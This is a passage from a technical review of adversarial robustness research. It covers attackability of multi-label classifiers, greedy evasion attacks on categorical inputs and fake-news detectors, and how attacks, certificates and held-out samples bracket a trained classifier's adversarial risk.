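Yang and colleagues conclude from these bounds that the clean loss, the attack strength and the spectrum of the weights, including their rank, jointly determine attackability. A vacuous bound can't establish this, because the true risk need not rise when one of the bound's terms does. It can still show that a low clean loss and a small spectral norm are sufficient for a low adversarial loss when data is plentiful, since the deviation terms vanish as $n$ grows. It can also help researchers choose what to measure.

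The rank term is not specific to attacks, since the identical term appears in the bound Yang and colleagues derive for the same classifiers without an attacker. The two bounds differ only by $C\varepsilon$, which depends on the spectral norm. If the theory explains anything about rank, it explains why low-rank classifiers generalise better, with or without an attack.

A classifier of the lowest rank can be the easiest to attack. Suppose ten labels have weight vectors of length 1 and an input has the same margin γ for each label. If the vectors are orthogonal, the rank is 10. An alteration of length γ can then flip one label, but flipping all ten takes a length of $\sqrt{10}\,\gamma\approx3.16\gamma$. If the ten vectors are identical and the true labels are too, the rank is 1 and an alteration of length γ can flip all ten labels. Unlike the rank, the spectral norm is larger for the classifier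 that is easier to attack, at about 3.16 for the identical vectors and 1 for the orthogonal ones.

### Estimating attackability greedily

To measure attackability without trying every set of labels, Yang and colleagues build up a set $S$ of flipped labels one at a time. Their algorithm, Greedy Attack Space Expansion (GASE), works as follows:

1. For each label outside $S$, it computes $|h_j(x+r)|/\|\nabla h_j(x+r)\|_2$ at the current altered input. For a linear score this is the exact distance to the label's decision boundary, and for a network it is an estimate.
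2. It adds a label with one of the smallest ratios to $S$.
3. It runs a targeted attack, such as projected gradient descent, to find a small alteration that flips every label in $S$.
4. It repeats these steps until the alteration exceeds the budget.

The estimate is the average size of $S$ over the test inputs. A plain greedy search runs an attack for every candidate label in every round. It needs 164 attacks to flip 10 labels out of 20, while GASE needs 9.

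If an attack flips a set of labels within the budget, the size of that set is a lower bound on attackability, but the search can miss a larger set. In the example with labels A, B and C, the search starts with A because A is nearest. It then can't add B or C, so it reports 1 instead of the 2 it would get by flipping B and C.

Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee for randomised greedy search, but for a different objective, the number of flipped labels minus the squared length of the alteration. The search reaches at least a quarter of the best value. If the best attack flips eight labels with a squared length of 4, its value is 4, and a search that flips a single label with a very small alteration comes close to the guaranteed value of 1. The proof also replaces the scores with linear approximations, so the guarantee is only approximate for networks.

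In experiments, GASE flipped about as many labels as the plain greedy search on all four data sets, and both flipped more than random selection or a method that ranks the labels once at the start. Raising the total loss as fast as possible also worked badly, because the loss can grow when labels that are already wrong become more wrong.

### Low rank and adversarial training in experiments

The four data sets are Creepware (966 stalkware apps, 16 labels), Genbase (662 proteins, 27 labels), VOC2012 (17,125 photographs, 20 labels) and Planet (40,479 satellite images, 17 labels). Yang and colleagues used linear support vector machines for the first two and Inception-V3, a deep convolutional network, for the image sets. They penalised the nuclear norm of the weights (the sum of the singular values) to lower the rank, but only in the final layer for the networks.

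On every data set, stronger penalties made the classifiers less attackable, and the penalty had a clearly larger effect than adversarial training. Adversarial training alone made no drastic difference, but combining the two worked better than either alone. ResNet-50 networks showed the same general trend on the image data. On Creepware, results were consistent when projected gradient descent was replaced with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful alteration.

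Their follow-up, *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification* (Yang, Han and Zhang, 2021), gives the label counts for three of the data sets. The table pairs these counts with clean F1 scores from the 2020 paper for the same kinds of model and the same penalties. An F1 score combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. Micro F1 pools all the labels, while macro F1 averages the scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

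| Data set and $\ell_2$ budget | Penalty | Wrong labels under attack | Clean micro F1 | Clean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.5 | none | 13.5 of 16 | 0.760 | 0.662 |
| | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.752 | 0.620 |
| | 0.01 | 4.3 | 0.600 | 0.343 |
| VOC2012, 10 | none | 10.8 of 20 | 0.827 | 0.736 |
| | 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.819 | 0.709 |
| | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.602 | 0.143 |
| Planet, 2 | none | 13.1 of 17 | 0.822 | 0.361 |
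| | 0.01 | 10.5 | 0.819 | 0.347 |
| | 0.1 | 7.1 | 0.695 | 0.192 |

The best result is on Creepware, where a penalty of 0.001 halves the count and lowers micro F1 by less than a point. On the image sets, a penalty that barely affects clean performance lowers the count by about a fifth. The larger reductions come with a sharp drop in macro F1, which means the classifier no longer recognises many of the labels. Macro F1 falls similarly on Genbase, from 0.733 without a penalty to 0.209 with a penalty of 0.1.

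A low count is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is useful. A classifier that never assigns a label would get 2.07 labels wrong per app on Creepware, 1.39 per photograph on VOC2012 and 2.87 per image on Planet, whatever the attacker does. These are the average numbers of true labels, and all three are lower than any count in the table.

The comparison with adversarial training has a related weakness, because Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the nuclear-norm penalty over a wide range but only switched adversarial training on or off. A strong enough penalty makes any classifier almost unresponsive to its input, so it isn't surprising that the penalty produced the larger changes.

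The experiments also do not isolate the effect of rank, because the nuclear norm can fall when the rank falls or when all the weights shrink. For ten weight vectors of length 1, the norm is 10 if they are orthogonal and 3.16 if they are identical, so the penalty encourages labels to share a direction. Sharing a direction is the worst arrangement in the earlier example. Since the counts fell anyway, other effects must have outweighed this one, perhaps larger margins relative to the weights or fewer labels for the attacker to remove.

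### Alignment between labels

The 2021 paper addresses shared directions explicitly. It measures how easily an attack transfers between labels, meaning how far an alteration that flips one label also helps to flip others. For linear scores $h_j(x)=w_j\cdot x$, an alteration $r$ changes the margin of label $j$ by $y_jw_j\cdot r$. The largest total reduction in the margins of any set of labels is ε times

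$$C_{W,z}=\max_{b\in\{0,1\}^m}\Big\|\sum_{j=1}^mb_jy_jw_j\Big\|_2 ,$$

where $b$ selects the labels to attack and $z=(x,y)$ is the example.

For two labels with unit weight vectors, $C_{W,z}$ is 2 if $y_1w_1$ and $y_2w_2$ are identical, so an attack can reduce the summed margins by 2ε. If they are orthogonal, $C_{W,z}$ is $\sqrt2$ and the reduction is 1.41ε. If they point in opposite directions, any perturbation that lowers one label's margin raises the other's, so the attacker can only attack one label, reducing its margin by at most ε. With 16 labels, the reduction in the summed margins is 16ε if all the vectors are aligned and 4ε if all are orthogonal.

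The difference also affects how many labels an attacker can flip. If both margins are 0.8 and the budget is 1, an attacker can flip two aligned labels with an alteration of length 0.8. Flipping two orthogonal labels requires a length of 1.13, which exceeds the budget, so the attacker can flip only one.

Labels that exclude each other can also be aligned. Suppose a satellite image is labeled "clear" and not "cloudy", and the classifier uses opposite weights for the two labels. Their true values are also opposite, so $y_1w_1=y_2w_2$, and one alteration can remove "clear" and add "cloudy".

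This leads to the main claim of Yang and colleagues' second paper, which is that a classifier exploiting correlations between labels is usually more accurate on clean inputs, but it also aligns the labels' decision boundaries, which helps the attacker. This claim is hard to reconcile with the advice to lower the rank of the weights, because low-rank weights must share directions.

### Conditional mutual information

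The 2021 bound replaces the rank with conditional mutual information (CMI), a measure of how much a trained classifier reveals about its training sample. Suppose there are $n$ pairs of examples, and a coin toss for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training sample. CMI is the amount of information the trained classifier gives about the tosses when all $2n$ examples are known. It is zero if the learner ignores the data, and reaches its maximum of $n\ln2$ if the classifier reveals every toss.

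With the hinge loss summed over the labels, Yang and colleagues prove that on average over training samples

$$R_\varepsilon\ \le\ \hat R_\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}\;\mathbb E_z\Big[\sup_W\big(\ell(W,z)+C_{W,z}\varepsilon\big)^2\Big]} ,$$

where the supremum covers all the weights that the learner might produce. The empirical adversarial risk $\hat R_\varepsilon$ is in turn at most the clean sample risk plus ε times an average of $C_{W,z}$. If there are 10,000 examples, the CMI is 50 and the root mean square of the worst loss under attack is 5, the square-root term is 0.5. If the classifier reveals every toss, the term is about 5.9, which is larger than the worst loss itself.

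Unlike the rank, alignment appears in the part of the bound that depends on the budget, so the theory connects it with the attack. For a linear classifier, $C_{W,z}\varepsilon$ is the exact amount by which an attacker can reduce the summed margins, so the connection is not just an artifact of the proof.

The other half of the claim, that alignment lowers the clean risk by lowering the CMI, has weaker support. Yang and colleagues bound the CMI by the entropy of the weights plus the entropy of the data, and argue that aligned weights have lower entropy. But the CMI can never exceed $n\ln2$, and the entropy of $2n$ independent examples is greater than that when each example has more than half a bit of entropy. Their bound is therefore looser than $n\ln2$ for realistic data. If the weights are stored at finite precision, their entropy alone is an upper bound on the CMI. This supports the intuition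 that alignment lowers the CMI, but a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the CMI falls.

### Training against transfer

The 2021 paper also introduces the Soft Attackability Estimator (SAE), which requires no budget. For each label, it divides the gradient of the score by the score, which gives a vector whose length is one over the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The SAE is the length of the longest sum of these vectors over any set of labels. A greedy search approximates this maximum. The SAE grows as the boundaries get closer or more aligned.

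SAE ranked five classifiers in the same order as GASE on each of the three data sets. This is a limited test, because the classifiers on each data set differ only in the strength of their nuclear-norm penalty. The two measures can disagree in other cases. For example, a single label at distance 0.01 gives an SAE of 100, while ten aligned labels at distance 0.2 give an SAE of 50. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip all ten labels in the second case but only one in the first, assuming the others are far away.

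Yang and colleagues then added a version of SAE to the training loss as a penalty. The table shows micro F1 under attack for this method and three alternatives. The "separate labels" method penalises each label's gradient individually, so it does not account for alignment.

| Data set and budget | No penalty | Nuclear norm | Separate labels | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creepware, 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
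| Creepware, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| VOC2012, 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| VOC2012, 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Planet, 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Planet, 1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The SAE penalty gave the highest micro F1 in every row, and its lead over the "separate labels" method is the best evidence that alignment matters in practice. But none of the methods gave strong protection. On Planet at a budget of 1, micro F1 fell from 0.82 without an attack to at most 0.13.

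The added robustness also came with worse performance on clean data. On Creepware, as Yang and colleagues strengthened the SAE penalty, micro F1 under attack rose from 0.34 to 0.53, while clean micro F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and clean macro F1 from 0.66 to 0.46. The average absolute cosine between the labels' weight vectors fell from 0.23 to 0.12, but this average includes each label's cosine of 1 with itself. Between different labels, the average fell from about 0.18 to 0.06.

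These results are consistent with a trade-off between using label correlations and resisting attacks. They don't prove that alignment is the cause, because the penalty also shrinks gradients relative to margins. The comparison between methods would be more convincing at equal clean accuracy.

### Inputs without small changes

Categorical inputs, such as the functions listed in a malware record or the words in a text, can't be changed by small amounts, because a program either calls a function or it doesn't. The budget therefore counts altered features, as it did for the toy spam filter. With 100 features, ten possible values for each and a budget of five, there are about 4.4 trillion ways to change exactly five features.

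In this setting, *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) uses "attackability" differently, to mean how close a greedy search is guaranteed to come to the best attack. At each step, the search makes the single-feature change that most raises the score of the wrong class in combination with any of the features already selected.

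The guarantee depends on how far the benefits of separate changes predict their joint benefit. Let $g(S)$ be the highest wrong-class score that an attacker can reach by changing features in the set $S$. The submodularity ratio is

$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\ \frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big[g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\big]}{g(S\cup A)-g(S)} ,$$

where $A$ is a set of further features up to a limited size. For a ratio of at most 1, the greedy search reaches at least a share $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible value. This is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and 10% for γ = 0.1.

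The greedy search can fail on a filter that flags any message containing "prize" or "urgent". If a message contains both words, it stays flagged when only one is removed but gets through when both are. Since neither removal has any gain on its own but the joint gain is nonzero, γ is 0 and the search has no information to guide it.

Wang and colleagues prove that γ has a higher lower bound when the classifier's score stays close to its linear approximation, so smoother classifiers are more attackable by their definition. This is still compatible with the Lipschitz bounds, because the guarantee is relative to the best attack, which can be much weaker on a smooth classifier. Suppose the best attack raises the wrong-class score by 0.2 on a smooth classifier and by 0.9 on a rough one. Greedy search might be guaranteed to achieve 63% of the first increase but only 10% of the second, or 0.13 and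 0.09.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, Bao, Han and colleagues use an information-theoretic analysis to identify the factors that affect adversarial risk. They show that greedy search can also certify robustness if the classifier satisfies a mild smoothness condition. An approximation guarantee can work as a certificate because it limits how much stronger the best attack can be than the one the search found. If greedy search raises the wrong-class score by 0.1 and always achieves at least 39% of the best increase, no attack within the budget can raise it by more than about 0.26. Bao and colleagues report that experiments on safety-critical data confirm the effect of the risk factors they identified.

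Later work also looks for properties of the classifier that predict its risk. The measure that Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) propose in *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* combines two such properties, the classifier's sensitivity to each feature and the shape of its decision boundary. Like SAE, it doesn't require an attack.

### What attacks on text and logs measure

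*AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for testing such classifiers without access to their internals. The paper compares the full greedy search with two methods that need fewer queries. One considers a random selection of features at each step. The other, a bandit method, balances trying new features against returning to those that worked. For five changes to an input with 100 features and ten values each, the paper's formulas give about 30,000 queries for the full greedy search and about 1,000 for the bandit method. Other methods use gradients to make the search more efficient. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) uses them to choose promising features, and *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) turns the whole search into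 a continuous problem.

Orsini and colleagues tested fake-news detectors of the time on two data sets. The attacker could paraphrase up to 35% of an article's sentences on FakeNewsNet and replace up to 10% of the words on LIAR, a set of short political statements. The table includes detectors that use word2vec, GloVe or BERT to turn text into numbers. The clean accuracies are approximate because they are calculated from the reported percentage drops.

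| Data set | Detector | Clean accuracy | Full greedy search | Slot-machine search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNewsNet | word2vec, feedforward | 92% | 55% | 57% |
| FakeNewsNet | BERT, feedforward | 82% | 13% | 19% |
| FakeNewsNet | BERT, recurrent | 83% | 24% | 26% |
| LIAR | GloVe, recurrent | 58% | 11% | 17% |
| LIAR | BERT, convolutional | 61% | 20% | 33% |

The two BERT detectors on FakeNewsNet have almost the same clean accuracy, but one is right nearly twice as often under attack. BERT-based detectors were also the least robust on FakeNewsNet but among the most robust on LIAR, so neither clean accuracy nor the use of BERT is enough to predict robustness. The LIAR detectors were right only about 60% of the time on a two-class problem before any attack, so their answers were probably easy to change.

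The measured accuracy also depends on the search method. For the last detector in the table, accuracy is 33% under the slot-machine method, 20% under the full greedy search, and 16% under the search that chooses features at random at each step. The random search lowers accuracy the most even though it has the weaker theoretical guarantee. Each attack had a time limit, which may have helped the faster search.

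They also tested DeepLog, a recurrent network that detects intrusions by predicting the next event in a system log. Changing up to five events in a window of ten destroyed its accuracy at predicting events, and the attack on whole sessions eliminated its ability to detect abnormal ones. Five events is a large change, since it is half of the window. A much smaller change can be enough for text. In *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2020) reduced character-based convolutional networks to chance accuracy by changing five characters.

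These attacks are direct evidence of vulnerability, as long as the altered input still serves the attacker's purpose. A paraphrase may change what an article claims, and removing a function call may stop malware from working. Wang and colleagues leave this problem to future work, and *AdvCat* accepts optional rules about which changes are permitted.

The guarantees explain less of the measured damage. The theorem in *AdvCat* limits the lead that the correct class can keep after a greedy search. If γ is 0.5 and the best attack just erases the lead, the lead after a greedy search can still be as large as 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks in the experiments often did much better than such a guarantee requires, and γ can't be inferred from accuracy after an attack. Testing the predicted link with smoothness would require estimating γ for several classifiers and comparing the attacks with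 the best possible one on inputs small enough for an exhaustive search.

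## One trained classifier and a held-out sample: bracketing its adversarial risk

Most of the bounds so far cover every classifier in a class, or every classifier on a distribution. Someone about to deploy one trained classifier needs a bound for that classifier alone. A held-out sample, meaning labelled inputs not used in training, gives such a bound without a complexity term.

For each held-out input, let $r_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs on it or on some alteration within the budget, and 0 otherwise. For a deep network, $r_i$ is usually too expensive to compute exactly, but the tester can limit it from both sides. Let $a_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs without an attack or the tester's attack succeeds. Let $c_i$ be 0 if the classifier is right and a certificate proves that no alteration changes its answer, and 1 otherwise. Then $a_i\le r_i\le c_i$ for every input, and averaging gives

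$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\ \le\ \hat R_\varepsilon(f)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c_i ,$$

where $\hat R_\varepsilon(f)$ is now the empirical adversarial risk on the held-out sample.

Suppose there are 10,000 held-out inputs. The attack breaks 3,000, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and the certificate covers 6,000. The other 1,000 are undecided, so the sample risk lies between 30% and 40%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent values between 0 and 1, relates this to the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

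$$\big|\hat R_\varepsilon(f)-R_\varepsilon(f)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

For δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 1.4 percentage points, so the adversarial risk lies between 28.6% and 41.4% with 95% confidence.

The size of the network doesn't matter here, because the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. The tester may choose the attack after seeing the sample, or combine many attacks, since every successful attack still counts towards $r_i$. But if a designer uses the same sample to pick the best of 100 networks, the inequality has to hold for all 100 at once, and the allowance rises to 2.0 points. More data shrinks this allowance but not the ten-point gap in the middle, which remains until someone finds a better attack or certificate.

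Bounds from the training sample generally need a complexity term. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *The Benefits of Adversarial Defence in Generalisation*, argue that attacks make this term smaller, because a class has more trouble fitting random labels when an attacker can alter every input. Their estimates for pairs of MNIST digits fell as the attack budget rose, but these are not estimates of the Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses. Their formula relies on an input's losses under the two possible labels adding up to 1. Under attack, they can add up to 2, because an input near the boundary can be an error whichever label it has. For linear scores, the symmetry argument of Awasthi and colleagues shows that an attack never lowers the true complexity.

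### Certificates from the slope near an input

The simplest certificate divides the margin by a Lipschitz constant. If the scores have Lipschitz constant Λ in $\ell_2$, an alteration of length $t$ changes the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda t$, so no alteration shorter than the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,\Lambda$ can change the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, but an alteration of length 0.07 erases it. A network designed to have Λ = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of 0.24.

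Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) replaced the steepest slope anywhere with the steepest slope near the input. Let $g_j(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the score of class $j$, and let $L_j(t)$ be the largest dual norm of the gradient of $g_j$ within distance $t$ of $x$. An alteration of length at most $t$ lowers $g_j$ by at most $L_j(t)$ times its length. The prediction therefore cannot change within the radius

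$$\max_{t>0}\ \min\Big\{t,\ \min_j\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(t)}\Big\}.$$

The earlier one-input network with score $\max(0,x)-3\max(0,x-1)$ shows the benefit of a local certificate over a global one. At $x=0.4$ the score is 0.4. The slope has absolute value 2 beyond $x=1$, so the global certificate has radius $0.4/2=0.2$. Within 0.4 of the input the slope is at most 1, so the local certificate has radius 0.4, which is the exact distance to the boundary at $x=0$.

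For a deep network, finding $L_j(t)$ is again a hard maximisation, and a valid certificate needs an upper bound on it. The CLEVER score (Weng et al., 2018) estimates $L_j(t)$ instead of bounding it. The method computes the gradient at random points in the ball, keeps the largest norm from each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima to predict the largest norm in the whole ball.

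The prediction can be too low if the samples miss a steep region. In 784 dimensions, only about one part in $10^{236}$ of a ball's volume lies within half its radius of the center. If the classifier's score drops sharply only in that inner part, random points will practically never land there, and the radius CLEVER computes will be too large. The CLEVER score may still be useful for comparing networks, but it cannot give the upper end of the bracket.

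Overestimating a slope is safer, because it only weakens the certificate. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects one such overestimate. Earlier work gave the Lipschitz constant of the sigmoid, a common activation function, as 1, but it is ¼. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, the correction reduces the layer-by-layer bound on Λ by a factor of about a million.

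### Intervals and branching

Other certificates track the range of values each unit can take. Interval bound propagation starts with the range of every input feature and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. It is fast but treats units as if they could reach their extremes independently.

If the same one-input network starts at $x=0.9$ with a budget of 0.35, the input can be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.25, so the first unit is at least 0.55 and the second is at most 0.25. Interval propagation therefore gives a lower bound on the score of 0.55 − 0.75 = −0.2, which is too low to prove that the score stays positive. But the first unit is lowest at $x=0.55$, where the second unit is zero, so these two extremes can't occur together.

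Branch-and-bound removes this error by splitting the problem at $x=1$, where the second unit switches on. Below 1 the score is $x$, which is at least 0.55. Above 1 it is $3-2x$, which is at least 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, so the answer is safe. The true distance to the boundary is 0.6, while the exact global slope gives a radius of 0.45 and interval propagation gives 0.3.

A verifier that considers every case is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves robustness or finds a successful attack. But 100 undecided units can produce up to $2^{100}$ cases, and Brau and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Practical verifiers combine fast bounds with branching and stop at a time limit.

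Attacking first and verifying only the inputs that survive saves time. *FocusBranch* (2026) does this for attackers who may change a limited number of pixels, and Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report that attacking first made verification five times faster. When a study runs only an incomplete verifier, accuracy under attack is still an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports it as such.

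### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certify a different classifier built from the original one. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, classifies many noisy copies of the input, and outputs the most common answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers, and let $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ be the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the certified radius is

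$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 90% and $p_B$ = 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. After smoothing, $\Psi^{-1}$ of each class's probability has Lipschitz constant $1/\sigma$, however irregular the original classifier is. On this scale, the top class's lead is $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)$. An alteration of length $t$ reduces that lead by at most $2t/\sigma$, so it stays positive for any $t$ below the radius.

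More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but it also makes the images harder to classify. The tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, which limits the radius to 1.23 when σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 1.9.

A certificate may also be wrong because it relies on sampling. If each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of error, the upper end of the bracket in the example rises from 41.4% to about 41.5%. The attack has to target the same smoothed classifier that the certificates cover, because a lower bound on the original network's risk and an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's risk do not bracket either one.

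Smoothing with Gaussian noise is poorly suited to $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, certifying that radius requires the classifier to give the same answer on about 99.97% of noisy copies of the image.

### How wide the bracket is now

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report attacked and certified accuracy for the same networks at the same $\ell_\infty$ budgets. They train a teacher network adversarially, then train a student network on attacked images to match the teacher's predictions on the clean images. A second loss term keeps the student's interval bounds tight. They attack the student with AutoAttack and verify it with a branch-and-bound tool. The table converts their accuracies to error rates, in percent.

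| Data and budget | Clean error | Risk is at least | Risk is at most | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15 | 5.36 | 6.02 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20.79 | 31.61 | 34.92 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 46.31 | 63.31 | 64.16 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 59.94 | 68.86 | 71.81 | 2.95 |

Each test used 10,000 images, so Hoeffding's inequality adds 1.4 points on either side. At 8/255, this puts the CIFAR-10 student's adversarial risk between 62.0% and 65.5%, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the sample size. The interval assumes that the test images did not influence the choice of network. For risks near zero, an exact binomial interval is much narrower than Hoeffding's and adds only roughly 0.2 points for the first row.

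Other networks trained for certification show the same pattern. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), the brackets for CIFAR-10 are about 3.2 points wide at 2/255 and 0.1 to 0.4 points wide at 8/255.

These narrow brackets come with a large loss of accuracy. At 8/255 the student errs on 46% of clean images, compared with 26% for its teacher. The teacher also does better under attack, with a measured error of 58.0%, but the verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, did not prove robustness for any of the first ten. Melis and colleagues report the teacher's certified accuracy as approximately zero. Ten failures are weak evidence for that figure, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a certified accuracy of up to 26%. The top of the teacher's bracket could therefore be anywhere from 74% to 100%. The teacher may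 well be more robust than the student, though no one can yet prove it.

By contrast, Deshmukh and colleagues report 94% certification at small perturbations for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. This doesn't contradict the failures at larger budgets, because certification depends strongly on the budget. But it shows that adversarial training alone doesn't necessarily make a network impossible to certify.

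A designer who ranks networks by certified accuracy may be measuring how easy they are to verify. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues compared their method with CC-DIST, which makes the student match the teacher's internal features. Their student's robust accuracy was between 65.2% and 68.4%, while the CC-DIST student's was between 59.8% and 70.0%. Their student has the higher certified accuracy, but the CC-DIST student may be more robust.

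On TinyImageNet, lowering the weight of the interval term raised both clean and attacked accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, which made the bracket much wider. The interval term evidently helps the verifier more than it helps the network resist attacks.

The highest certified accuracy in their CIFAR-10 comparison, for perturbations of up to 8/255, is 40.4%. It belongs to SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose error on the test images is therefore guaranteed to be at most 59.6% under any such perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps about 74% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation size, but it is a different network, so the two figures do not bracket the risk of either one.

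For $\ell_2$ budgets, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the best certified accuracy yet among Lipschitz networks. They keep the weight matrices orthogonal during training, which preserves lengths, and scale the network to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a budget of 1 was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks.

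An $\ell_2$ certificate also gives a weak guarantee against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. BRONet-L, the network introduced in the 2025 paper, has a certified accuracy of 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 108/255. Every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 1.94/255 falls within that budget, so the 42.5% certified accuracy also holds for these attacks. The measured accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 2/255 is 68.8%. Ignoring the small difference in budget, the bracket is about 26 points wide, because the $\ell_2$ ball contains many changes that the $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot make.

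### Errors in the certificates

The upper end of the bracket is only as reliable as the program that issues the certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues used formal verification to examine a certifier for Lipschitz networks and found exploitable flaws in its reference implementation. In one demonstration, the certifier certified a network as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a budget of 1.58, but attacks succeeded on more images than that figure allows.

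The power method, which estimates a layer's spectral norm by repeated multiplication, is a common source of error. Its estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives a Lipschitz constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Low-precision arithmetic can also invalidate a certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic.

Attacking the certified inputs partly checks the certification program. If the attack breaks any of them within the budget, then $a_i=1$ and $c_i=0$ for that input, which is impossible if the certificate is sound. If the attack breaks none, the program could still be wrong, because the attack may have missed a vulnerable input.

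### A two-sided bound from the training data

Holding out data is costly when there is little of it. Campi, Carè and colleagues, in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, bound adversarial risk from both sides using only the training sample. Their main case is support vector regression, which predicts a number $y$ from an input $u$ by giving an interval. The predictor is a band of half-width $h$ around a linear function, and it errs if $y$ lies outside the band. Training minimises

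$$h+\tau\|w\|_2^2+\rho\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i ,$$

where $\xi_i$ is the distance by which example $i$ lies outside the band, and τ and ρ are positive constants. To make the band more robust, the learner can add a finite number of altered copies of each example, and $\xi_i$ then measures the worst of them.

The bound depends on the number of critical examples. An example is critical if

- some alteration that the attacker may make puts it outside the band; or
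- the example itself, or an altered copy used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the band.

Examples of the first kind measure the empirical adversarial risk. Those on the edge show how closely the band fits the sample. Removing an example whose training copies are all strictly inside the band would leave the band unchanged, so such examples can serve as evidence about new data even though they were in the training set. The 2019 learner for VC classes uses a similar idea, since its final classifier depends on only a few training examples.

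If $s$ is the number of critical examples, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − β

$$\underline\varepsilon(s)\ \le\ R_\varepsilon\ \le\ \overline\varepsilon(s).$$

The two functions come from the roots of a polynomial that depends only on $N$, $s$ and β. Both approach $s/N$ as the sample grows. The theorem's only conditions on the data are that the examples are independent and come from one distribution, and that the distribution of the output $y$ given $u$ has a density. The lower bound also requires every altered copy used in training to be one that the attacker could make. The attacker may have infinitely many options even though training uses only a few copies.

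In a simulation with 500 examples, a band trained without altered copies had 24 critical examples, so its adversarial risk was between 1.6% and 11%. Training with four altered copies of each example made the band 13% wider and reduced the number of critical examples to 7, so the risk was at most 5.5%.

Campi and colleagues also used two angles to predict the lift of a remotely piloted model aircraft in stalled flight, with 1,350 NASA measurements from 12 flights. Without altered copies, 108 critical examples gave an adversarial risk between 4.8% and 12.0%. With altered copies, the band was 18% wider, and 14 critical examples gave a risk between 0.2% and 2.9%. Both results hold with 99.99% confidence. At the same confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would give an interval about 12 percentage points wide, even with all 1,350 measurements held out and none left for training.

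As a check, they measured errors on four other flights and multiplied the error rates by four to approximate an attacker with four options. The results, 7.6% and 1.4%, lie within the bounds. This is only rough support, because the factor of four is a heuristic and the flights differ naturally rather than through alterations chosen to cause errors.

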